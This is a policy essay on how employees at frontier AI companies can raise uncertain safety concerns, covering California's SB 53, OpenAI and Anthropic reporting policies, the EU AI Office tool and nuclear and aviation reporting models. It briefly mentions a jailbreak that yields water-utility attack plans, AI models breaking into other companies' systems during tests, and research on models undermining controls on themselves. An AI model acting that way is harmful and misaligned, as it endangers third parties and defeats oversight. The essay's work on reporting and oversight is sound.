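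The law firm Goodwin (2017) criticised an earlier California law that used the same standard. Judges had previously required employees to show they would suffer irreparable harm without an order. Goodwin objected that an employer could now have to take someone back and work with them for many months before the court decided the case. The judges in McCauliff's survey put "reasonable cause to believe" at about 41% on average, so a company might have to take back someone who will probably lose. That is a burden, but a few awkward months are easier for a company to recover from than a forced move abroad is for an employee.

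SB 53 left California's maximum penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per employee for each violation. LawAI contrasts this with the $1 million maximum for other breaches of SB 53. A large frontier developer has revenue of over $500 million a year, so it takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes. Gitau and colleagues suggest a federal penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, which would make the maximum for such a company more than $5 million.

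The $10,000 goes to the employee, and a lawsuit can cost the company far more in damages and legal fees. Ganz and Koch recommend letting only employees recover their legal fees, as California does. Otherwise, people with uncertain evidence might risk having to pay the company's legal fees if a judge found their grounds too weak.

### The employers' objections

All these protections have disadvantages for employers. A mistaken report can delay a release and leave a colleague under suspicion for months. LawAI adds that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain its competitors' secrets by hiring their staff.

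Some employees may also report for tactical reasons. An engineer who expects to lose their job next month could file a vague safety complaint now and rely on the 90-day presumption. In the Hamburg experiment, the employees most likely to lose their jobs often made false reports when any report earned protection. California's rules are stricter. The engineer would need reasonable cause for the complaint, and the employer could rebut the presumption with a poor performance review that predates the complaint.

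Lawmakers can also punish people who lie. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to penalise those who knowingly report false information. In the United States, knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the government is a federal crime. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such penalty, though someone who knows that a report is false can't have reasonable cause to believe it.

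A penalty for knowingly making a false report should apply to a tester who invents a transcript, but not to one who wrongly believes that a real transcript shows a workable attack plan. If companies could threaten the second tester with prosecution, they would silence the people whom a reasonable-belief standard is meant to protect. A prosecutor should therefore have to prove that the employee knew the report was false, and an investigation that finds no danger doesn't prove that.

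Penalties for lying don't prevent honest mistakes from leaking secrets or harming reputations. Lawmakers can limit that harm by protecting only reports made through secure official channels, an option LawAI suggested. A confidential office could check the water utility plans and find that they don't work, without publishing the jailbreak or the manager's name. The protected channels should still include the employee's own managers. Otherwise the tester would have to go to the government to be protected, even when a colleague could have explained the mistake.

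## How can companies handle concerns that are not yet certain?

A company can check an uncertain concern faster than any court or regulator, because it has the logs, the model and the people who ran the test. Our tester needs an answer within eight days. A judge might take years to decide whether the company retaliated, and could do so without deciding whether the attack plans work.

### The channel that SB 53 requires

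Under SB 53, large frontier developers must have a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the employee each month on the status of the investigation and the actions it has taken in response. Each quarter, the company must also give its officers and directors a summary of reports and responses, excluding anyone a report implicates.

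The quarterly summary makes it harder for a middle manager to keep a concern from superiors, as Lawrence Mulloy did with Thiokol's objections. The monthly update lets employees see when nothing is being done and, as LawAI points out, report the concern elsewhere. But both are too slow for our tester, whose first update might arrive three weeks after the release.

SB 53 doesn't explain what makes a reporting process "reasonable". LawAI worries that a company could put the process under its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or under an executive who might be the subject of a report. The law also doesn't set confidentiality rules for the process, or require an investigator who understands AI, a deadline for reaching a conclusion, or a pause in the release while someone investigates.

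An anonymous channel gives weak protection when few people can use it. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and lets only the 25 it considers covered submit reports. Anyone who saw the release record could notice that the latest model did not get its outside review, but the company would know that a report about it came from one of those 25 people. Opening the channel to everyone would hide the author much better, though it would do little to hide our tester, because only three people have seen the transcripts.

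The company could have an outside firm receive reports and pass on only the facts an investigator needs. It could forbid managers from trying to find out who wrote a report. If it also reviewed a few releases at random, a review, like a routine inspection by an authority, would not prove that somebody had complained.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their staff

In 2025, AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* found that OpenAI was the only one of six leading companies to have published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since published one too. One insider told AIWI that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about their company's procedures. An employee who is still unsure about a concern has a particular reason not to ask, since asking may suggest that they have something to report.

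In its current policy, OpenAI (2026) tells staff who aren't sure whether something is misconduct to "tell us anyway". It promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith, which it defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred" or that a safety concern needs more attention. Our tester could easily believe either. But this definition is stricter than the standard for using SB 53's internal channel, which is honest belief. Someone who honestly but carelessly misreads a log doesn't meet OpenAI's definition, but hasn't acted in bad faith either, because that means knowingly raising a false or misleading concern.

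An AI safety concern can be about any risk of harm to customers, other people or society, with no minimum number of deaths. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in testing and failure to follow its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. All the tester's worries would count as AI safety concerns.

OpenAI's response depends on whether it treats the report as misconduct or as a safety concern. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI gives no deadline for this check, which it says isn't a formal investigation. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders, to an internal safety advisory group or to the board's Safety and Security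 Committee, but it doesn't have to.

The tester might not know which kind of report to make. OpenAI counts an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. A manager who honestly attributed three bad runs to chance hasn't intentionally breached the framework. But OpenAI also counts any breach of law as misconduct, and SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. A tester at OpenAI could therefore report a possible breach of SB 53 and ask for an investigator and a date.

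Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only noncompliance with its responsible scaling policy. In its review of the first version, AIWI noted that the policy covered *suspected* noncompliance, that employees could report anonymously through the service NAVEX, and that research partners and evaluation organisations seemed able to use it too. Anthropic handles other breaches of law or company rules under an unpublished policy.

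In February 2026 Anthropic added a way to ask informally about possible breaches, as it told the Future of Life Institute for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). This is a good idea for uncertain employees. The tester could ask, without accusing the manager of anything, whether three bad runs in 40 amount to "significant" help. It would help more if the person who answered also recorded the answer where the next tester with the same question could find it.

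OpenAI and Anthropic differ on access to the board. OpenAI names a board committee that can receive safety concerns, though employees normally reach it through the compliance team. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives and gave Anthropic no marks. A tester might need that channel to raise a concern about a release date set by the chief executive, though may not need it if the problem is their own manager.

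A published policy may still be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that such policies create no legal rights unless they expressly grant them, and that American technology companies usually keep the power to dismiss staff at will. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier policy for sending reports through the legal team that would defend the company. The compliance team now manages OpenAI's anonymous line, but its members also work for OpenAI.

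### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute asks AI companies whether their policies protect people who report in "good faith" or with "reasonable cause to believe", instead of requiring certainty. Two companies said yes in the July 2025 round, published as the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The table shows the answers from a later 2025 round and from summer 2026, along with the institute's scores out of 10 for each policy's overall quality. The earlier scores come from the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

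| Company | Answer in 2025 | Answer in 2026 | Score, November 2025 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Skipped, reporting no changes | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | No response | Yes | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | Yes | No response | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Z.ai | Declined to answer | Skipped, reporting no changes | 0.0 | 0.0 |

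No company in the table answered no, but a yes doesn't show which standard a company uses. A company can answer yes if it requires either good faith or reasonable cause, so one that protects every honest report gives the same answer as one that dismisses people for unreasonable mistakes. The institute could find out which standard applies by asking what happens to an employee who honestly misreads a log.

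Accepting uncertain reports also seems to be easier for companies than handling them well. xAI got full marks for its standard of belief but only 1.0 overall. In the summer index, the companies did much worse on how they investigate, with OpenAI scoring 6, Google 5, Anthropic 3, Meta 2 and xAI 0. None of the nine companies in the index got any points for measuring whether its system works, for example by tracking outcomes or asking employees who had used it whether they were satisfied.

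The scores depend mostly on documents and on the companies' own answers, and some are doubtful. OpenAI got full marks for giving feedback within three months, although it promises that only for misconduct. Its policy describes two-way anonymous communication, but it got no marks for that. Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the survey, but the institute notes that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces $50,000 for each breach. An employee at Meta might reasonably give more weight to that enforcement than to the score.

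### How nuclear regulators handle disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has a formal process for its own employees who think the agency got a technical question wrong. They first discuss it informally with a supervisor. If that doesn't settle the matter, they can submit a written "differing professional opinion" without accusing anyone of misconduct. The opinion describes the agency's position, how and why the employee disagrees, and what might happen if the agency ignores the concern.

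After an official has screened the submission, a senior manager appoints a small panel of people who took no part in the original decision. The employee can suggest members. The panel interviews the employee, examines the evidence and sends its findings to the senior manager, who decides the matter and explains the decision in writing. An employee who still disagrees can appeal to a more senior official and can ask the agency to publish the file.

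Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, submitted such an opinion in 2013. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its safety analysis had assumed. Peck argued, without predicting an earthquake, that the reactors should shut down until somebody had shown they could withstand one. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. But unlike Roger Boisjoly on the night before the Challenger launch, Peck got a written answer from people who hadn't made the original decision.

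An NRC panel considers whether a technical position is correct, while OpenAI's safety reviewers consider whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Our tester's manager may well be the right person and has read the transcripts, so a reviewer following OpenAI's approach could close the concern without anyone asking a water engineer about the plans. But OpenAI's approach is quicker, and some safety decisions depend on how much risk to accept, which a technical panel can't settle.

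An AI company that copied the NRC would need reviewers who understand the model but have no stake in its release. In a secretive company, everyone who knows enough may work on the same team, so the company would have to give someone outside that team access. It would also need to write down its position and the reasons for it, such as why it treated a result as chance, so that employees could disagree with it and reviewers could assess it.

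The full process can take months, but the NRC has a faster one, called non-concurrence, for unsigned documents. An employee attaches an objection to the draft, the people responsible for the document respond in writing, and the official who signs it sees both. This would suit a release that is eight days away. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. A tester who thinks a draft summary leaves out an important result could attach an objection.

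### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration started a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

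A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway writes down what happened and why. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may call the pilot to ask for details. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They then remove anything that identifies the pilot, send back the part of the form with the pilot's name as a dated receipt, and add the rest of the report to a public database. The analysts don't decide who was at fault, and the pilot doesn't have to prove anything.

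If a pilot reports a mistake within ten days and the FAA learns of it in another way, the FAA will normally find a violation but impose no penalty. The mistake must have been unintentional, the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years, and the policy doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

An engineer who set up a hacking test might worry that they had left its internet connection open. Reporting the concern could prevent a break-in at another company, but the engineer could lose their job. An AI company could follow the FAA's approach and promise not to punish employees for honest mistakes they report within ten days. It could still dismiss someone who opened the connection deliberately or hid the result.

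Sharing reports of near misses with other companies could be even more valuable. Anthropic searched its own logs only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A notice that "a contractor's test machine had internet access that nobody knew about" might have prompted the same search in the spring, even without naming the company or the model.

Companies would need to trust whoever received these reports, since a rival could learn a lot from them. NASA, which collects safety reports from aviation workers, doesn't compete with airlines or punish pilots, and AI companies would need a recipient in a similar position. It is also much easier to hide an author's identity in aviation, where a report could have come from any of hundreds of thousands of workers. An AI report might describe an experiment that only four people have run, so the recipient might have to publish only the general lesson.

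The aviation system also can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report. Fifty reports about open internet connections could mean that the fault is common or that one company encourages its staff to report it. But even one report is reason enough for other companies to check for the fault.

### Do internal systems work?

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) provides the best-known evidence. It examines more than a million reports from employees of American public companies that used NAVEX, which is also Anthropic's provider. Companies that received more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system went with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less in settlements over three years.

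A company may receive very few reports because its staff have given up on the reporting system, rather than because it has fewer problems. Before an AI company treats a year without a safety report as good news, it should check that employees know where to send one. About half of those who answered AIWI's survey may not know.

But the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Most of the reports also concerned ordinary workplace problems such as harassment or theft, which an investigator can often confirm by interviewing people. An investigator can't find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack next year by interviewing it. A company could also avoid lawsuits by settling complaints quietly without fixing the danger.

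AIWI cites research by Kohn and others which found that more than nine in ten employees who accused companies of retaliation under the federal whistleblower laws had reported internally. AIWI suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, but the figure alone doesn't show that. If 95 of 100 whistleblowers report internally, and one in five suffers retaliation whichever route they choose, we would expect 19 cases among the internal group and one among the rest. Internal reporters would make up 95% of the cases without facing any extra risk.

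AIWI also notes that three-quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first tried to solve the problem inside their organisation. Employees whose companies fixed the problem would have had no reason to go to the SEC, so we can conclude from this figure that internal channels sometimes fail, but not how often.

### Eight days to a decision

A company could combine the most useful parts of these systems to handle our tester's concern before the release. The extra work makes sense when the tester and the manager disagree and the answer could change the release. The company shouldn't do this for every odd result, because testers find those every week.

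On the first day, the tester should record the observation separately from its interpretation. The observation is that the model wrote plans for attacking a water utility in 3 of 40 runs with a particular prompt. The interpretation is that at least one plan would probably work. The colleague can agree with the observation while rejecting the interpretation.

The manager's explanation that the result was due to chance is also an interpretation, and the tester can check it. If the jailbreak worked in only 1% of runs, three or more successes in 40 would happen less than 1% of the time. A very rare fault is therefore a poor explanation for the result, though the manager could still be right that the plans are harmless.

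The tester, the colleague and the manager should next write down what would change their minds. They might agree that a water engineer will read the plans, and that the company will delay the release if the engineer thinks any of them could work. They could also run the prompt another 400 times, which should produce about 30 plans if the first rate was typical and about four if the true rate is 1%. Before the results arrive, whoever wrote the framework should explain what "significant" means. Nobody at Uber seems to have done this for Robbie Miller's count of damaged cars.

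By the second day, the company should choose a reviewer outside the team, preferably somebody whose pay and promotion don't depend on the release. The reviewer must be able to see the original transcripts and consult an expert on water systems, but doesn't have to be one. If nobody inside is independent enough, the company may need an outside evaluator.

The reviewer should answer by the fifth day, which leaves three days to fix a fault or postpone the launch. The company must also decide in advance what happens if there is no answer. If the launch goes ahead by default, the manager can get it through by delaying, but if it stops by default, any employee can block it by filing a concern the night before.

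A reasonable compromise is to hold the release unless a named executive signs a statement that the concern is unresolved and explains why the company is going ahead. The executive can then overrule a frivolous objection in ten minutes, but can't later claim not to have known about a concern, as four senior officials did after the Challenger disaster. The directors should see the statement the same day rather than in the quarterly summary.

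When the reviewer closes the concern, they should record the reason and what would justify reopening it. For example, they might write that all three plans rely on commands that the utility's software doesn't accept, and that the company should repeat the test if it gives the model access to technical manuals. Writing only "not a risk" would be too vague. The tester should be able to read the entry and record any disagreement.

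If the company gives the model those manuals six months later, somebody can find the entry and run the prompt again, even if the tester has left.

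## How can authorities and outside experts test an uncertain report?

If the company won't examine the three attack plans, our tester may want to take them to someone outside who will. A law can protect people who report concerns when their evidence is weak, but this does little good unless those who receive the reports can tell which ones to pursue.

Suppose an authority has three people to handle reports about AI, each working 200 days a year. Reading a report and asking a few questions takes half a day, and a proper check takes ten days. If 400 reports arrive, the first reading uses 200 of the 600 working days and leaves time to check 40 reports, or one in ten. If a lower threshold for reporting brings in 1,000 reports, the first reading takes 500 days and leaves time to check only ten. The staff will then find fewer dangers unless they get much better at choosing which reports to check.

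They need to understand AI to choose well. Whoever reads our tester's report should see that three successes in 40 are too many for a very rare fault to explain, and should next check whether the plans name real software. They need the legal power to get the company's records, because the tester may have described the transcripts without copying them. They also have to keep the tester's name secret and be able to ask follow-up questions, since people who are unsure often don't know which details matter.

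In their guide, Ganz and Koch recommend technical expertise, confidentiality, anonymous reporting, fixed deadlines, and published figures on how many reports arrive and what becomes of them. They also stress that an agency must have the power to act on a report. They argue that without deadlines, employees tend to expect that nobody will act. Ganz and Koch consider this expectation the main reason people stay silent.

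### The EU AI Office's tool

The AI Office began taking reports through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* in November 2025. People can use it if they have a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models or to a provider of another AI system that the office supervises. According to eucrim, this includes contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Users can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous.

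The tool also has a secure inbox through which the AI Office can ask questions without learning who is answering. If our tester sends the transcripts but forgets to mention which safeguards were switched on, the office can ask, which it couldn't do with an anonymous letter.

Three dedicated staff members receive all the reports, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). They need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with anyone else. AIWI advised the AI Office on its policies for the tool, so it isn't a neutral judge, and it acknowledges that it can't verify the protections in practice.

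The EU's Whistleblower Directive gives national authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to provide feedback, or six in justified cases. The AI Office has promised to meet the same deadlines. Our tester might get an acknowledgement the day before the release. The Directive defines feedback as an account of what the authority has done or plans to do, and why, so even after three months the tester may learn only that an inquiry is under way.

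The AI Office welcomes information about breaches of the AI Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", but the Directive protects only people who report breaches. The researcher who fears that the company will lose control of its models could use the tool, but might have no protection except anonymity. The same is true of an employee in California, who can write to the AI Office but can't claim protection under EU law.

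Employees should also choose the right form. The Commission has a separate complaints tool that anyone can use, with or without a professional connection to the company. However, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, warns that those complaints aren't anonymous.

The AI Office has strong powers to check the reports it receives. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. When the tool opened, before those powers applied, AIWI wrote that the office had not yet proved it could enforce the Act. The Commission doesn't appear to have published the number of reports received, so it is hard to judge whether three people are enough.

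### California's two recipients

In California, covered employees can report dangers to the Attorney General, while companies report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can report incidents to that office too.

In April 2025, before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold (2025) suggested, in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a single secure hotline or office for AI reports. Without one, they expected there would be no clear chain of command for handling the information or getting it to people who could act on it. They thought handling reports well might matter even more than protecting people from retaliation.

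SB 53 divides reports between two state offices. Suppose a model breaks into another company's systems. The developer tells the Office of Emergency Services that the damage was minor, and an analyst tells the Attorney General that the logs show something worse. Someone has to notice that both reports describe the same incident. SB 53 allows the two offices to pass reports to other state agencies but doesn't require them to.

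An employee who picks the wrong office could also lose protection. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of law-breaking to any government agency, so our tester could report the breach of the safety framework to either the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53's danger clause covers reports to the Attorney General and federal authorities, but not to the Office of Emergency Services. The colleague who tests whether the model helps with chemical weapons knows of a danger but no breach, and so should write to the Attorney General.

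The California Attorney General's staff are mostly lawyers, and the state's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so neither office was an obvious place to find AI experts. Ganz and Koch list both kinds of office among those that need technical expertise or ready access to it. In a report advising California on carrying out SB 53, Singer and colleagues write that the state must decide how to triage incident information and do more to build up the field of AI evaluation.

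The Office of Emergency Services has since recruited one of that report's writers. Another now works at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. California is competing with AI companies for the same small group of experts, and the companies can pay far more.

SB 53 also sets no deadline for the Attorney General to respond. Companies must send monthly updates to employees who report internally, but an employee who reports to the state could wait indefinitely. California hasn't yet published a count of reports.

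### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Whistleblower cases from other industries offer some evidence about the people an AI reporting office would have to attract. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker answered 58 questions about each case using interviews, news articles and academic sources, which usually took between 90 minutes and three hours.

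Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 (57%) faced retaliation, and possibly as many as 20 (67%), because three records are unclear. Reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57%. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

At least 26 of the 30 had moral motives and at least ten had a grudge, so at least six had both. An office that rejected reports from resentful employees would have missed some important ones.

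Only four people tried to stay anonymous, and two of them were later exposed. Beri and Baker think anonymous whistleblowers are probably more common than this, because a named person makes a better news story and is more likely to appear on a list of notable cases. The sample also leaves out people whose reports achieved nothing and people who never reported. Even if the 30 had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 74%.

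The sample is also of limited use for studying uncertain reports, because at least 90% of the people in it understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Hardly any of them were in our tester's position, so the study is much more informative about what people lose by reporting than about how they deal with doubt.

One of Beri and Baker's ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office is an advice service that would help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe there has been a violation. Our tester could then get an opinion before making a formal report. The advisers should probably work separately from the investigators, or people may be afraid to describe a half-formed suspicion. The advisers would also have to make clear that a judge might disagree with their advice.

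The office would accept anonymous reports online or through a lawyer, and publicise itself through compulsory training at AI companies. It would also pay rewards. The SEC gives successful whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need more because they risk such lucrative careers. 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $300,000, a little over six months' pay for a typical Anthropic engineer. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law would get nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

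Rewards could also attract false reports. Beri and Baker argue that these do little harm to compliance as long as the office doesn't punish companies because of them. But staff still have to read them. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and critics say it has only 30 to 50 people to sort them, which works out to two to three tips per person every working day. Beri and Baker therefore want the AI office to have more staff and money than earlier programmes had.

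### Asking an expert without revealing the facts

An employee who isn't ready to report anything can ask an independent expert a question through Third Opinion. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched the service in December 2024 (*Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*, 2024). According to *Launching Third Opinion*, the founders had spoken to more than 50 people in the field and found that insiders often couldn't test a concern because few people understood it and confidentiality agreements kept them from discussing the details.

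The employee sends a question through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. Staff discuss it with the employee on an anonymous call, help reword it, and look for experts with no ties to the company. They then relay answers and follow-up questions between the employee and the experts. The service is free and deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

AIWI's *Third Opinion* page gives the example of Tom, who works at the fictional Omega AI Labs and worries that it doesn't publish its test results. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. Staff help him ask instead what should determine whether a lab publishes its results, and what leading labs have done. An expert can answer these questions without knowing where Tom works.

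Our tester could use the service to ask how often a jailbreak must succeed before other developers consider it significant. The answer would help clarify what the framework means, but not whether the plans would work, since the tester can't show them to the expert. Adding details would make the answer more useful but also make the tester easier to identify. AIWI advises people to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question. If the question mentioned a water utility, 40 runs and a release in eight days, the tester's manager would immediately know who wrote it.

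The answers can take several weeks, which is too long for our tester. AIWI can't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right, and a court could force it to hand over any conversation it hasn't yet deleted. If the expert saw no cause for concern, a tester who reported anyway might later need a good reason for disagreeing, because judges consider what the employee knew at the time.

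An employee who needs to share the actual evidence can speak to a lawyer or an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Most such organisations have no AI specialists of their own, according to AIWI's *Contact Hub*, but they can ask AIWI to bring some in.

### Evaluators inside the company

Since October 2026, a few outside experts have been able to see the evidence directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how the company has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence from the company they evaluate, so they shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially.

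If our tester worked at Anthropic, a METR evaluator might be able to read the transcripts and have the prompt rerun the same day. No regulator could act that quickly. The check, like a routine inspection, also needn't reveal that anyone had complained.

Good access doesn't always settle a question, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. The published version also omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, but outsiders can't fully check its reasoning.

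In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks are more limited. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review the company's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Our tester's concern, that a person will use the model to attack a water utility, falls outside both projects.

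NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the work because OpenAI allowed it voluntarily. Apollo Research has at least secured the right to publicly explain the limits on its work, which could help employees see which problems it isn't looking for.

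It is less clear whether employees may take a concern to these evaluators. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover "employee discussions", but this may let assessors question staff without letting staff approach them. An employee would be unwise to guess, because OpenAI said it dismissed three researchers in October over how they had worked with an outside evaluator. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that the company used to encourage staff to draw on independent safety organisations, and that employees no longer know "where the line is". Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cites the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous.

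California law might not protect the employee either, because neither of the state's two whistleblower laws lists outside evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report. Companies could solve this by promising in writing that staff may show evaluators anything the evaluators are already allowed to see, and that the company will treat these disclosures as internal reports.

An evaluator would then need a clear question to answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. Here, the evaluator could test the manager's claim that the three bad runs were due to chance. Apollo Research also warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect the company's decisions. An evaluator who agreed with our tester might still have no power to delay the release.

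### Holding a report until someone else files one

Several employees may each have a piece of evidence too weak to report on its own. In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a solution called an information escrow, in which an employee leaves a report with a trusted intermediary who passes it on only if somebody else files a matching one. One of their main examples was sexual harassment, which victims may be more willing to report if they know they won't be the only accuser.

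An analyst at an AI company might report that a model had described its target as a real business. A network engineer might separately report that a test machine had sent traffic to the internet. Either observation could have an innocent explanation, but together they strongly suggest a break-in and are better evidence than two reports of the same remark. An escrow could also connect people at different companies, such as Anthropic and Irregular, who would otherwise have no reason to share what they had seen.

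Whether an escrow helps depends on how many people can see the problem and how much more willing it makes them to come forward. Suppose five employees have each noticed something, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it directly to an authority. If they decide independently, there is a 67% chance that the authority hears from at least one of them. If the escrow raises each person's chance of filing to 50%, there is an 81% chance that at least two will file and the reports will go through. But if the escrow doesn't make them more willing, that chance is only 26%, and the authority is much more likely to hear nothing than it would be without the escrow.

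With only two witnesses, the escrow works less well than direct reporting, even if it makes them more willing to report. The authority would have a 36% chance of hearing from one of them directly, but only a 25% chance of getting a matched pair through the escrow. With one witness, the escrow would never pass on a report. Only three people have seen our tester's transcripts, and one of them is the manager who dismissed the result. The tester's report would probably reach the authority only if the colleague who doubts two of the plans also filed one.

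Matching reports is also harder for AI than for harassment, where an intermediary can look for two complaints that name the same person. The analyst and the network engineer might use no technical terms in common. They could both enter the model's name and the test date, but someone would still have to understand both reports and ask where each employee got the information. If both had heard the same rumour, like the Washington police officers who believed a story about a shopping mall, the escrow would have counted one weak piece of evidence twice.

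Waiting for a match can also be dangerous. The first of Anthropic's four break-ins took place in January 2026 and the next in April. An employee who noticed the first and put a report in escrow might have waited three months for a match, and it would have come only because another model had broken into another company.

An escrow for AI concerns would therefore need a way to forward unmatched reports. An employee could set a date on which the intermediary must forward their report even without a match, and the intermediary could forward any report of an immediate threat to life at once. Our tester might choose the third day, leaving an authority five days to contact the company before the release.
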